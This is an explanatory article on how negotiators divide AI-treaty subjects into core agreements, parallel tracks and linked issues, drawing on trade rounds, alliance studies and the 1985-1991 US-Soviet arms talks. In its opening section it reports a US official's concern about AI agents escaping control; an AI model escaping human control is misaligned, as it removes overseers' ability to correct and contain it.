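# Core agreements and parallel tracks in international negotiations on AI development

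## What a core agreement, a parallel track and a linked issue are

International negotiations on artificial intelligence (AI) are talks in which governments try to agree on common rules for the development, testing, sale and use of AI systems. Some involve two countries, and others are open to every state. The talks usually cover several subjects, so negotiators must decide early which ones belong in the main agreement and which should go to separate groups that meet alongside the main talks.

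The 2026 talks between the United States and China show how subjects accumulate. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that during President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quoted officials from both sides, who stated different concerns. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaping control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman spoke of "AI for good and for all" and wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*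 (2026) reported that President Donald Trump met Xi again in November, in Shenzhen, and that Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

Suppose these two governments and a few dozen others went further and negotiated a treaty on AI development. Some delegations would come because they fear an accident with a powerful model. Others would fear that chips sold to a university will end up in a rival's military laboratory. Poorer states would ask what they stand to gain from a technology they do not make. If the negotiators put all of this into one text, a dispute over chips could hold up the rules on accidents. If they negotiated chips separately, the delegations that care most about chips might ask why they should sign anything before those talks finish.

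### The working vocabulary

The *core agreement* is the text that the parties mainly want, the one whose signature or entry into force they would count as success. By signing, a government authenticates the text and sometimes also consents to be bound by it. Entry into force is when the text binds the states that have ratified it or consented in some other way (Salpin, Kreilhuber and Mrema, 2007, *Glossary of Terms for Negotiators of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). The two can be years apart. Governments adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982, for example, and it entered into force in 1994. Delegations may also disagree about which text is the core. In the imagined treaty, most might want a duty to test new models, while one or two came only for the chip rules.

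A *track* is a strand of negotiation with its own mandate, participants and timetable. Climate negotiations ran on two parallel tracks for some years. An archived climate *Glossary* records that the parties to the Kyoto Protocol set up a group in 2005 to consider what industrialised countries should commit to after 2012, and that a 2007 conference in Bali created another group, under the parent convention, to negotiate a stronger international deal. Both groups worked on the same subject, but under different mandates and treaties.

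A *working group* negotiates or studies one track and reports to the main talks. Salpin and her co-authors define the term in two ways. During a conference, a working group is a subdivision of the plenary (the full meeting of the parties) with a mandate to negotiate particular agenda items. Between conferences, it is a standing or temporary body that gives advice. The plenary must formally adopt whatever a subdivision approves, so a working group cannot conclude a deal by itself. Its mandate and scope are set out in a document called its terms of reference. If those terms allow a group on AI chips only to study the market, the group cannot negotiate export rules.

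*Issue linkage* means making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another. Scholars use the term in two ways. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, defines it as "the simultaneous negotiation of multiple issues for joint settlement". *The Politics of Linkage* (2017) defines it as a state making its own action on one issue contingent on what another state does in a different area. This second kind of linkage does not require the issues to be on a common agenda. The Nixon administration, for example, wanted Japan to limit its textile exports and tied the matter to the return of Okinawa, then under American occupation. It made no such link with Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, which posed a similar threat to the American textile industry. A government today could likewise withhold its reports on AI incidents until it received export licences for chips.

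Linkage can also be a rule of the talks rather than one government's tactic. In *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, Conconi and Perroni (2000) call this "tie-in", a requirement that agreements cover several areas of the parties' relations. Its strictest form is the single undertaking, under which nothing is agreed until everything is agreed.

*Unlinking* issues means dropping the dependence between them so that the parties can settle one alone. Political scientists also use the term "delinking", though not always for two subjects of the same negotiation. For example, Lohmann (1997), in *Linkage Politics*, derives conditions under which governments do better to delink domestic issues from international ones.

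A *precondition* is narrower than a link: it is a rule that the parties cannot sign a text, or that the text cannot take effect, until another track has finished. A president who tells reporters that he will not sign without progress on chips has made a link, which he can drop at any time. A treaty clause to the same effect is a precondition, and he would need the other parties' consent to remove it.

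*Diversion* is the movement of chips, material, models or know-how from an approved user or purpose to an unapproved one, for example by resale through a third country. Chips get most of the attention, but models are also a concern. After the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026, Bessent spoke of a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to an agency report published in The Standard as *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

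### Four ways to treat a contested matter

In the imagined treaty, the core is a duty to test every frontier model (one at or near the highest capability reached at the time) before release, and the contested issue is chip exports. Negotiators can handle that issue in four broad ways.

| Treatment | If the chip question stays open | What the AI example would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Put it in the core | There is no finished treaty | One text contains both the duty to test and the rules on chip exports |
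| Negotiate it in parallel, with a link | The testing text may be ready, but it has to wait | A chip working group meets separately, and the testing treaty takes effect only when that group has finished |
| Negotiate it in parallel, without a link | The testing treaty goes ahead | The chip group meets separately, and the testing treaty takes effect whatever the group achieves |
| Postpone it to a protocol or annex | The testing treaty goes ahead, with a place reserved for chips | The treaty contains a general duty to prevent diversion, and a later protocol supplies the chip rules |

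Putting the matter in the core makes the treaty what diplomats call a package deal. Salpin and colleagues define this as a proposal on several issues, not necessarily related, that delegations must accept or reject as a whole. Climate negotiators are used to bargaining over many issues at once. Jepsen points out in *Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed* that they deal with adaptation, finance and technology transfer as well as emissions. An AI package could be similarly broad, with access to computing power instead of finance.

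Linked parallel talks differ from a package mainly in who negotiates each issue. Engineers and customs officials can work on chips while diplomats and safety researchers work on testing, but if the chip talks fail, the testing treaty still can't go ahead. The link can also run in only one direction. Governments could agree to make the chip rules depend on the testing treaty but let the treaty go ahead regardless.

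Without a link, the rules of the negotiation let each track end when it is ready, but they do not oblige any government to sign. A government that cares mostly about chips can attend the testing talks without objecting, then delay ratifying the treaty until it likes what the chip group has produced. That government is still linking the two issues, even though the negotiators removed the link from the rules.

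Postponement usually relies on a *framework convention*, a treaty of general duties to which the parties add detailed protocols later. Each protocol is a separate agreement that the parties must sign and ratify in its own right, so a state could accept a general duty to prevent the diversion of chips and never join the protocol with the licensing rules. An annex is normally part of the treaty itself. If governments leave an annex for later but bar anyone from signing the treaty until the annex is complete, disagreement over it can still hold up the treaty.

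### Official talks and Track II

Diplomats also use "track" to describe the official standing of the participants. Track I means official talks between governments. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) defines Track II as non-governmental, informal and unofficial contacts between private citizens or groups, and track 1.5 as unofficial meetings in which some government officials take part. This usage is separate from the one above, so a parallel track on chips could be wholly official, and a Track II meeting may have no official negotiation running beside it.

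Official talks can produce commitments between states and Track II talks cannot, partly for legal reasons. To act for a state at a negotiation, a delegate needs credentials, a document signed by a head of state or another high authority. Two professors who agree in Track II talks that AI should stay out of nuclear command have no such authority, so their agreement does not commit their governments. Delegates whose instructions do not cover a point can agree to it *ad referendum*, which means provisionally, until their government approves.

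Official talks do not always end in a text. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent reported that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Other governments have Bessent's summary of the understanding but no agreed wording they could hold either side to.

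Written results differ in how much they require of the parties. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals independently, from collaboration, in which they do something together. It counts the ministerial statement from the AI summit in Seoul, which 27 nations and the European Union signed, as coordination, and the joint testing exercise of the British and American AI safety institutes as collaboration.

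Track II meetings produce ideas and help people who may later advise their governments get to know each other. Guest and Williams suggest that participants compare experience with risk assessments and outside audits of models, look for agreement on "red lines" that no developer should cross, and discuss which international institutions are missing. Ideas from such meetings can enter an official agenda. Bucknall and his co-authors note that Western and Chinese academics at a recent Track II dialogue chose verification research as an area for cooperation. Verification means checking that other parties keep an agreement.

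Guest and Williams focus on two risks of informal talks. The first is proliferation, the spread of knowledge about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. Unlike diversion, which involves a leak from an approved user, proliferation in this sense can happen in an open conversation. The second is unintended disclosure of how capable a country's systems already are. A participant may reveal this on purpose, believing that candour builds trust, or by accident, while describing where a company is putting its research money. Guest and Williams recommend topics on which neither is likely, but do not say how much safety benefit a government should give up to avoid these risks.

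They also report that some US policymakers complain that Washington has to make concessions to China just to hold dialogues. If that is right, linkage can begin before any agenda exists, because China can seek concessions in exchange for agreeing to meet.

### Why AI is hard to divide

Negotiators can sort subjects into tracks only if the subjects are separable, but many subjects in AI involve the same equipment and knowledge. A cluster of advanced chips can run a commercial chatbot or large safety experiments, or, as Bucknall and colleagues warn, help to develop systems for intentionally harmful purposes. Models are just as hard to sort, because one that writes sophisticated computer code for a bank can also write it for a cyber attack. When a delegation offers poorer countries computing power as their share of the benefits, an export-control official sees a proposal to ship the same goods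 that the chip track is meant to restrict.

Safety research also raises competitive and security concerns. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its later behaviour, makes models both safer and more useful to their owners. Research on how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which few governments would share with a rival. American controls on semiconductors are explicitly intended to protect an American lead in AI, so a shared safety project that needed advanced chips in China would conflict with them.

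Some technologies have been easier to separate. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

Parts of AI safety may resemble that case more than others. Bucknall and his co-authors compared four areas and judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification research and shared protocols (in their usage, written procedures and good practice) than on joint infrastructure or joint evaluations of models. This is an expert assessment of where the risks lie, and no pair of rival governments has fully tested it yet. It fits what Washington and Beijing chose to discuss. In the speech covered in November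 by Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent described a channel for prompt warnings of serious incidents and an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. A government can do both without handing over its models or explaining how a failed system was built.

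## When linking issues helps and when it blocks agreement

A government may link two issues to force a concession, threatening to use its dominance or veto in one area unless others give way in another. It may also link them because a trade across the two would leave both sides better off. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most of the well-publicised linkages proposed in their time looked like attempts to extend power from one area to another. They used the economic theory of exchange to explain mutually beneficial linkages and considered how these could help governments complete more agreements.

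### Trading concessions across issues

Suppose governments A and B are negotiating over whether B will let A's inspectors into its AI laboratories and whether A will relax its controls on exporting AI chips to B. The numbers below are invented and represent what each government thinks it would gain or lose compared with no agreement.

| | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1: inspections alone | +6 | −2 | B refuses |
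| Issue 2: chips alone | −3 | +5 | A refuses |
| Both together | +3 | +3 | Both can accept |

Each issue fails on its own because one side would lose from it. Together they give A a net gain of 6 − 3 = 3 and B a net gain of 5 − 2 = 3. A "chips for safety" deal, which comes up again with the US–China talks, has this form. A's points and B's points don't have to measure the same thing, because each government compares the package only with its own position if there is no deal.

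Money can sometimes serve the same purpose as linking issues. If A paid B the equivalent of 4 points for the inspections, each side would be 2 points better off without having to discuss chips. But a government may struggle to explain to its voters why it is paying a rival, and the two sides would still have to negotiate the price.

Now suppose A adds a third demand that is worth 2 to A and leaves B worse off by 2. B still gains 1 from the package and may sign, though A now takes most of the benefit. If the demand instead leaves B worse off by 4, B's total falls to −1 and there is no deal until A drops it. Sebenius (1983) described these possibilities in general terms in *Negotiation arithmetic*. Adding or subtracting issues can create or widen the zone of possible agreement, which is the range of deals that every party prefers to no deal. It can also narrow or destroy that zone, or let one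 party use its power for a one-sided gain.

Sebenius applied a similar analysis to adding parties. If a third government, C, has to license the chip exports and loses 1 by doing so, A and B must offer C something in return. Because C can block the deal, it may ask for much more than 1.

Linkage also has drawbacks that the table leaves out. Sebenius listed unintended complexity, unforeseen connections between issues, and the expense of bargaining and gathering information. Carraro and Marchiori (2004) point out in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* that even the early advocates of linkage stressed that it raises transaction costs. In the example, officials who know about chip licences would have to judge whether an inspection clause is worth having, or wait for colleagues who can.

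The table's division into two issues is also an assumption. Haas (1980) argued in *Why Collaborate?* that governments redefine issues, and the links between them, as knowledge and political objectives change together. He illustrated the argument with cooperation on money, the oceans and technology transfer.

Political scientists call a link *tactical* when the subjects have little to do with each other and one side links them to get something it wants, and *substantive* when the parties believe that the subjects affect each other. The link between inspections and chips might start as tactical and become substantive if both governments came to believe that the number of chips in a laboratory determines how dangerous its models can be. Moving chips to another track would then be riskier, because inspectors who knew nothing about the chips could miss much of what mattered.

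### Postponing half of the bargain

If A and B are short of time, they might sign the inspection agreement now and leave chips for a later track. B would then accept a certain loss of 2 in return for a chance, *q*, of gaining 5. It gains on average, or at least breaks even, only if

−2 + 5*q* ≥ 0, so *q* ≥ 0.4.

The value of *q* depends largely on A. Once the inspections begin, A has its 6, and supplying the chips would reduce that to 3. If A looks only at this bargain, it has no reason to deliver, and it can avoid openly breaking a promise by letting the chip talks drift. B can foresee this, so it puts *q* well below the 0.4 it needs and refuses to sign, and both governments lose a deal that would have benefited them. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* (1998) describes the general problem that when the two halves of an exchange happen one after the other, the party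 that moves first risks exploitation and has to trust the other.

It also matters who goes first. If A supplied the chips first, it would be risking 3 for a chance of gaining 6, and would need to think B at least 50 per cent likely to keep its side of the deal. With these numbers, two governments that each thought the other 45 per cent likely to do so could make a deal only if B went first.

B could give A a reason to deliver by keeping the right to expel the inspectors if the chips never arrive. Suppose A thinks B would expel them with probability *p*, and that expulsion would wipe out A's gain. Stalling is then worth 6(1 − *p*) to A and delivering is worth 3, so A does better to deliver once *p* is above 0.5. The threat is believable because expelling the inspectors takes B from −2 back to 0. The threat is weaker if A learns most of what it wants in the first month, because B cannot take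 that knowledge back.

The governments could also divide both concessions into three equal parts and exchange them one at a time. B would then risk about 0.67 at each step instead of 2, and could stop as soon as A failed to deliver. This arrangement is weakest at the final exchange, when A can save 1 by withholding its last batch of chips and has no further inspections to lose. However, A may still care about its reputation in later talks with B.

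A precondition, such as the one that ties the WHO Pandemic Agreement to its unfinished annex, would protect B better, because B could agree to the inspection text early without risk. But neither side would get any inspections while the chip talks continue.

### The arithmetic of large packages

A package deal fails if negotiators can't agree on even one of its issues. Suppose a treaty covers five issues, and negotiators have a 0.8 chance of agreeing on each, whatever happens on the others. The chance that they agree on all five is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. With two issues, it is 0.64. If they negotiated the five issues on separate, unlinked tracks, they could expect four agreements on average, and the core would keep its 0.8 chance. This is the simplest argument for moving contested issues out of the core agreement.

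The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that each issue has a 0.8 chance of agreement whatever happens on the others. If each keeps its 0.8 chance but the results can depend on one another, the chance of agreeing on all five could be anything from 0 to 0.8. It would be 0.8 if all five depended on one cause, such as whether two leaders wanted a deal, so that they succeeded or failed together. It would be 0 if governments were willing to make only four concessions, so that one issue failed in every negotiation, with each issue failing in one negotiation out of five.

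The calculation also assumes that linking issues doesn't change the chance of agreement on each one. Linking can raise those chances, as in the example of inspections and chips, where neither could pass alone but both could pass together. It can also lower them, because a delegation that knows it can block everything may hold out for more than it would otherwise have accepted. The calculation also gives each issue only one chance to pass, while real negotiators can weaken the terms on an issue, drop it, or spend another three years on it.

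### The Uruguay Round

The Uruguay Round of trade talks ran from September 1986 to April 1994 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade rules that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO). More than a hundred countries took part, and 15 negotiating groups covered subjects from industrial tariffs and agriculture to newer matters such as services, investment and sanitary regulations. If each group had had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of agreement in all 15 would have been about 3.5 per cent. The governments did agree on a final package, but it took them more than seven years.

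The Tokyo Round of trade negotiations (1973–79) is an example of weak linkage between issues. Davis (2001) recounts in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* that the round's mandate called for a single undertaking, but it produced ten agreements from which governments could pick. Separate subgroups dealt with dairy products, meat and grains, and a country could decide whether to join the resulting commodity agreements whatever its position on other issues. The United States argued that it could not ratify a result without farm reforms, but it would not negotiate over its own farm protection.

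This suited the European Community, which wanted lower industrial tariffs but did not want to change its Common Agricultural Policy, the system that supported its farmers. According to *Agricultural Trade* (Schoppa, 2004), a review of a later book by Davis, the Community worked hard to keep the two deals apart, which essentially guaranteed that it would not have to change the policy significantly. Like A in the example, it could take the first half of the bargain without giving the second half in return.

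The link was harder to escape in the Uruguay Round because the agenda made all the negotiating groups part of a single undertaking from the beginning. The United States again insisted on farm reform, but this time it offered to negotiate on its own sensitive products, and it had the support of the Cairns Group, a coalition of agricultural exporters. At the 1990 meeting in Brussels, the Latin American countries walked out, saying they would not negotiate on anything unless the United States, the Community and Japan agreed to a substantive package on agriculture. The dispute in one negotiating group had now stopped work on the other fourteen subjects too.

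In December 1991 Arthur Dunkel, the director-general of GATT, produced on his own initiative a draft that bound all parts of the negotiations into a single text. Davis found that Japan's export association immediately endorsed the whole draft and urged the government to be more flexible on agriculture. Car makers and electronics firms do not normally lobby about rice, but the draft made their gains depend on it. Governments sometimes seek such effects. The United States has long used linkage to increase domestic support for trade liberalisation, according to Boram Lee, a political scientist at the London School of Economics.

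The final package lowered barriers to trade in farm and industrial goods and extended trade rules to services and investment. Japan ended its ban on rice imports and agreed to import 7 per cent of the rice it consumed. The European side gave up its variable levy, an import charge adjusted to protect its farm prices, and agreed to cut domestic farm subsidies by 20 per cent. The WTO came into being in 1995.

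Even so, the negotiators left much of the farm problem for later, and the agriculture agreement provided for further negotiations on reform. Schoppa notes that when Japan eventually set a tariff on rice, it chose a prohibitive level of about 450 per cent, and that the Europeans went on subsidising exports. Agriculture was one of the main issues that divided WTO members in Seattle in 1999, when they failed to agree on starting a new round. It also held up the next round, when a meeting in Cancún ended without progress, largely because developing countries were frustrated that richer ones would not make concessions on farm trade.

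The single undertaking therefore produced movement on the hardest issue, but everyone with an interest in the other issues had to wait several years. Schoppa attributes this delay largely to the difficulty of persuading developed countries to accept limited market opening and subsidy cuts. The delay may have been tolerable for trade in services. It would be more serious for a treaty on AI accidents, because the technology would keep changing while the negotiators argued about chips.

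### Evidence from farm trade

One round cannot show whether linkage produced the concessions, since governments might have made them anyway. In *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, Davis (2004) compared American negotiations with Japan and the European Union (EU) between 1970 and 1999. She concluded that an institutionalised link between agricultural and industrial issues encouraged farm liberalisation in both places. She ran an earlier version of the test on 267 cases in a 2001 working paper. Each case is one product, or group of products, in one negotiation, so beef counts as five cases because it came up in five American negotiations with Japan.

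Davis scored the strength of linkage from 0 to 3. Talks on agriculture alone scored 0, loosely connected talks on several sectors scored 1, and the Tokyo Round scored 2. The Uruguay Round scored 3, as did legal complaints that covered industry and agriculture together. She classed each outcome as no, minor or major liberalisation. She then estimated how linkage changed the chances of each outcome, holding constant other influences such as American threats, economic growth and budget pressure.

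For Japan, moving from no linkage to the strongest kind raised the chance of major liberalisation by 70 percentage points, plus or minus 11. Moving from no American threat to the most severe raised it by 38 points. A GATT panel ruling that Japan was breaking trade rules had almost as large an effect as linkage, raising the chance from 27.6 to 93.3 per cent, and usually involved no package. Such rulings had no significant effect on the EU. A state that wants movement on a difficult issue may therefore be able to seek a legal ruling instead of holding up a larger agreement, but whether a ruling works seems to depend on politics in the country that loses the case.

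Davis also describes the 1998 talks in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), where issues were not linked. The talks covered many sectors, but members could accept or delay agreements as they wished. Japan refused even a small concession on fish products, and Japanese business said little about it. When issues are unlinked, those who care most about the contested issue lose the allies who would have pressed for a settlement in order to get something else.

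There are two reasons to treat the 70 points with caution. The score measures the setting of a negotiation, not whether anyone offered to trade one concession for another. Much of the evidence for strong linkage also comes from a single event, the Uruguay Round. Based on the shares Davis gives, it accounts for about 47 of the product cases, and these are far from independent because they had the same deadline and many of the same negotiators.

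The estimate also depends on how the test is designed. In the version that replaces panel rulings with early legal consultations, the coefficient on linkage falls from 0.72 to 0.33 but remains statistically significant. In the main version, demands made by several countries at once were associated with less liberalisation. Their coefficient (−1.09) is about half the size of the full effect of linkage, which is positive. Many countries usually press for concessions together in a trade round, so the benefit of a round as a whole is probably smaller than the estimate for linkage alone.

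Schoppa raises a deeper objection that states choose the structure of a negotiation, and powerful states get the structure they want. Europe managed to separate farm trade from tariffs in the 1970s, but in the 1980s the United States had enough support to tie them together. If American power produced both the link and the concessions, the link may have had little effect. Davis replies that structures last once governments have set them up, and that governments would hardly argue so long about structures that made no difference. This is reasonable, but Schoppa would have found it more convincing if Davis had shown that something other than power determined the structure.

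Finally, Davis measured how much a government conceded on agriculture, not whether the wider agreement succeeded or how long it took. Her measure also sometimes overstates concessions, because it counts converting an import quota into a tariff as major liberalisation. A tariff can keep goods out almost as well as a quota, as the Japanese rice tariff shows.

### Evidence from military alliances

Poast asked whether an offer on a second issue makes any agreement more likely, which is closer to the question treaty negotiators face. He studied European negotiations over military alliances between 1860 and 1945, including some in which a state also offered cooperation on trade. Alliances and trade suit this question because governments often negotiate them separately, so a trade clause in an alliance treaty is probably part of a bargain.

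The main obstacle was that treaty collections include only successful negotiations, so they don't show how often trade offers failed to secure an alliance. Poast therefore searched diplomatic histories for talks that had collapsed. For the longer period from 1815 to 1945, he found 308 negotiations, of which 127 ended without agreement. He then used matching, which pairs each negotiation that included a trade offer with a similar one that did not, and compares their outcomes.

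In his doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, Poast put the effect for 1860–1945 at an increase of 36 percentage points, but this estimate rests on few offers. Of the 308 negotiations, 20 included an economic offer, and only 12 of those offers concerned trade. Historians may also have left out offers that did not lead to agreement, which would make linkage look more successful than it was. When Poast allowed for such missing offers, the largest effect consistent with the data and his assumptions fell to 23 points.

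Before 1860, by contrast, trade offers appeared to reduce the chance of an alliance by 51 points. The sample was very small, so this number deserves little weight, but Poast's explanation is still useful. European governments did not yet see free trade as valuable, and some suspected that it mainly served Britain. An offer can only help if the other side wants it, and it may do harm if the other side concludes that the government making it is desperate for a deal.

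Matching can make two negotiations comparable on things a researcher can count, such as the number of states involved, but not on how much the foreign ministers wanted an alliance in the first place. If governments tended to discuss trade only when the military talks were already going well, part of the 36 points would reflect their existing enthusiasm for an alliance rather than the effect of linking the issues.

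Poast also examined what happens after states sign an agreement, which matters for the problem of binding A. *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (2013) looks at alliances with buffer states, countries that lie between two rivals that have recently fought or are still fighting. Defending a buffer state is dangerous, so its allies have strong reasons to abandon it. In his dissertation, Poast reports that buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than other buffer states, and that their partners committed fewer opportunistic violations. Continuing trade may have given the partners something to lose by cheating. The partners may also have offered trade mainly to the countries they already intended to defend.

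Poast's later work gives less prominence to linkage. His book on alliance negotiations, as summarised in an International Security Studies Forum roundtable, explains success mainly by whether the states' war plans are compatible. When states disagree about whom to fight and how, talks are likely to fail, especially if the states have attractive alternatives to an alliance. The book's two main cases are the failed Anglo-German talks of 1901 and the creation of NATO. If this is right, an offer of trade might settle a close decision, but it would not give two governments a common war plan. Similarly, a government that wanted chips might sign an agreement to test dangerous AI models while still disagreeing with the other parties about which models are dangerous.

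## The US-Soviet nuclear and space talks, 1985-1991

From 1985 to 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons and missile defence in one set of talks in Geneva, the Nuclear and Space Talks. At first the Soviet government refused to settle any part without the rest. It dropped this condition for medium-range missiles in 1987 and for long-range weapons in 1989, and a treaty followed each time. The two governments never reached a new agreement on missile defence.

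### One negotiation, three groups

In *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2024), Nazarkin, a former head of the Soviet delegation in Geneva, describes the early 1980s as one of the worst periods of the Cold War. Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, both sides were deploying new missiles in Europe, and arms control talks had stopped. President Ronald Reagan had also announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down ballistic missiles, partly from space.

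In January 1985 the US secretary of state, George Shultz, met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to arrange new talks. The two men had different core agreements in mind. According to the *Editorial Note* from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, Reagan instructed Shultz to seek deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, keep strategic (long-range) arms separate from intermediate-range missiles, avoid a forum on space alone, and protect the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the US missile defense program. Gromyko chiefly wanted to keep weapons out of space.

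Gromyko proposed three groups under a single delegation on each side, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The groups would meet jointly from time to time and produce a joint final result. All measures would have to wait for a comprehensive solution except those, such as a pause in testing space arms, that were not "organically linked" to unsolved problems. Shultz replied that either side could in practice slow one group to get what it wanted in another, but he did not see why they should bar themselves in advance from concluding an agreement that both wanted.

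In the joint statement of 8 January, the governments promised to negotiate on space and nuclear arms "with all the questions considered and resolved in their interrelationship". The wording closely followed Gromyko's statement on arriving in Geneva, as the Los Angeles Times (1985) noted. But according to a record in the Reagan Library, Shultz had told Gromyko that the United States was seeking agreement in each of the three forums. The joint statement left open whether one group could finish before the others, so each government could interpret it to fit its own view. The delegations first met on 12 March, and the groups began separate work two weeks later.

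| Group | Subject | When Moscow dropped the link | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic arms | Long-range missiles and bombers | September 1989 | Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed 31 July 1991 |
| Intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) | Medium-range missiles, chiefly in Europe | February 1987 | INF Treaty, signed 8 December 1987 |
| Defence and space | Missile defence and weapons in space | Not applicable | No treaty |

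### Why Moscow tied missiles to missile defence

The Soviets argued that a missile defense would make American nuclear weapons more dangerous. Gromyko told Shultz that if the United States could stop Soviet missiles, it could strike first without fear of retaliation.

This mattered for a treaty on offensive weapons because a defence that could stop a fixed number of warheads would stop a larger share of a smaller force. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 3,000 Soviet warheads would survive an American first strike and a defence could stop 1,000 of them, leaving 2,000 to get through. If a treaty halved the surviving force to 1,500, only 500 would get through. The Soviet Union would have given up half its missiles and lost three-quarters of its power to retaliate. In the terms of the previous section, this was a substantive link, because the retaliatory power a side lost by cutting missiles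 depended on what the other side built.

Shultz answered that the fewer offensive weapons each side had, the less reason they would have to fear a defence, and that the fear would disappear if neither side had any. His colleague Robert McFarlane added that the United States had no plan for a first strike and would discuss any deployment with the Soviet Union. Gromyko replied that his country could not be asked to rely on one person's word.

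The argument was weaker for medium-range missiles. The Soviet ones could not reach most of the United States, so an American missile defense had less bearing on their purpose.

Both sides based their legal case on the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which strictly limited missile defences. The Reagan administration adopted a "broad interpretation" under which it could test new kinds of defence in space. The Soviet side wanted to confine research and testing to laboratories. Nazarkin recounts that the Soviets offered to cut strategic weapons if both countries promised not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for 15 to 20 years, which they later reduced to ten.

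### Reykjavik, October 1986

Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, came close to a far-reaching deal in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. They agreed that each side would remove its medium-range missiles from Europe and keep 100 medium-range warheads elsewhere. A working group under Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev and the American negotiator Paul Nitze worked out the main elements of a strategic arms treaty.

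By the last session both leaders were offering to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years. In the American record at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, Reagan said he had given ten and a half, because withdrawal required six months' notice. They disagreed about what the treaty would allow during that time. Gorbachev's formula, in the National Security Archive's *M S Gorbachev's Talks with R Reagan in Reykjavik* (1993), would have prohibited testing any space-based part of a missile defence in space. Reagan's final offer, in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, would have permitted the research, development and testing that the ABM Treaty permitted, which the Americans took to include tests in space.

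A second obstacle was that the Americans wanted both sides to eliminate all ballistic missiles by the end of the ten years but keep their bombers. Nazarkin points out that this would have taken away the weapons in which the Soviet Union was strongest and left the United States with its advantage in the air.

Because the issues were linked, the failure to agree on missile defence also blocked the deal on medium-range missiles, where little was left to settle. Shultz told reporters that the Soviet aim was "effectively to kill off the SDI program", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan ‘Magnificent’ but Talks Left U.S. Disappointed*. Within a week a Soviet spokesman had ruled out a separate agreement on the European missiles, saying "we cannot divide this package" (Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Bars Separate Euromissile Pact*).

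Politburo notes of 30 October, published by the National Security Archive, show that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's wording on SDI research. His shift came too late, because the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan and remove some of his closest aides. By May 1987 the United States was offering to stay in the ABM Treaty for only seven years, down from ten. The link had helped to produce a valuable American offer, but the Soviet side lost it by holding out for more.

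### Medium-range missiles go first

In early February 1987 a group of prominent Americans, including the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, visited Moscow. They told Akhromeyev that progress was impossible with the package and that the two countries should negotiate each issue separately. Akhromeyev defended the package. On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev sent Gorbachev, whom he advised, a memorandum in favour of untying it.

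The National Security Archive (2019) calls this the most powerful single argument for the change, and notes with surprise that Yakovlev did not base it on Soviet security or SDI. He wrote mainly about American politics, arguing that Reagan was weak, that the right wing dominated his administration, and that Moscow had two years left to get anything from him. He added that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear tests, which would damage its image in Europe, and that a bold offer could offset the harm.

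The Politburo made the decision the next day. Gromyko, who had designed the joint result in 1985, suggested that they "tear the SS-20s from the package", according to the minutes at the National Security Archive. He conceded that this would be a step backwards. The SS-20 was the main Soviet medium-range missile. Gorbachev announced the offer on 28 February, and his negotiator Yuli Vorontsov handed over the details in Geneva. In the text, which is in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, the Soviet government proposed a separate agreement on medium-range missiles "without delay", but insisted that cuts in strategic arms still depended on keeping weapons out of space.

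Reagan welcomed the offer on 3 March, saying that it removed "a serious obstacle" and was consistent with an understanding he and Gorbachev had reached in 1985 (Reagan Library, 1987).

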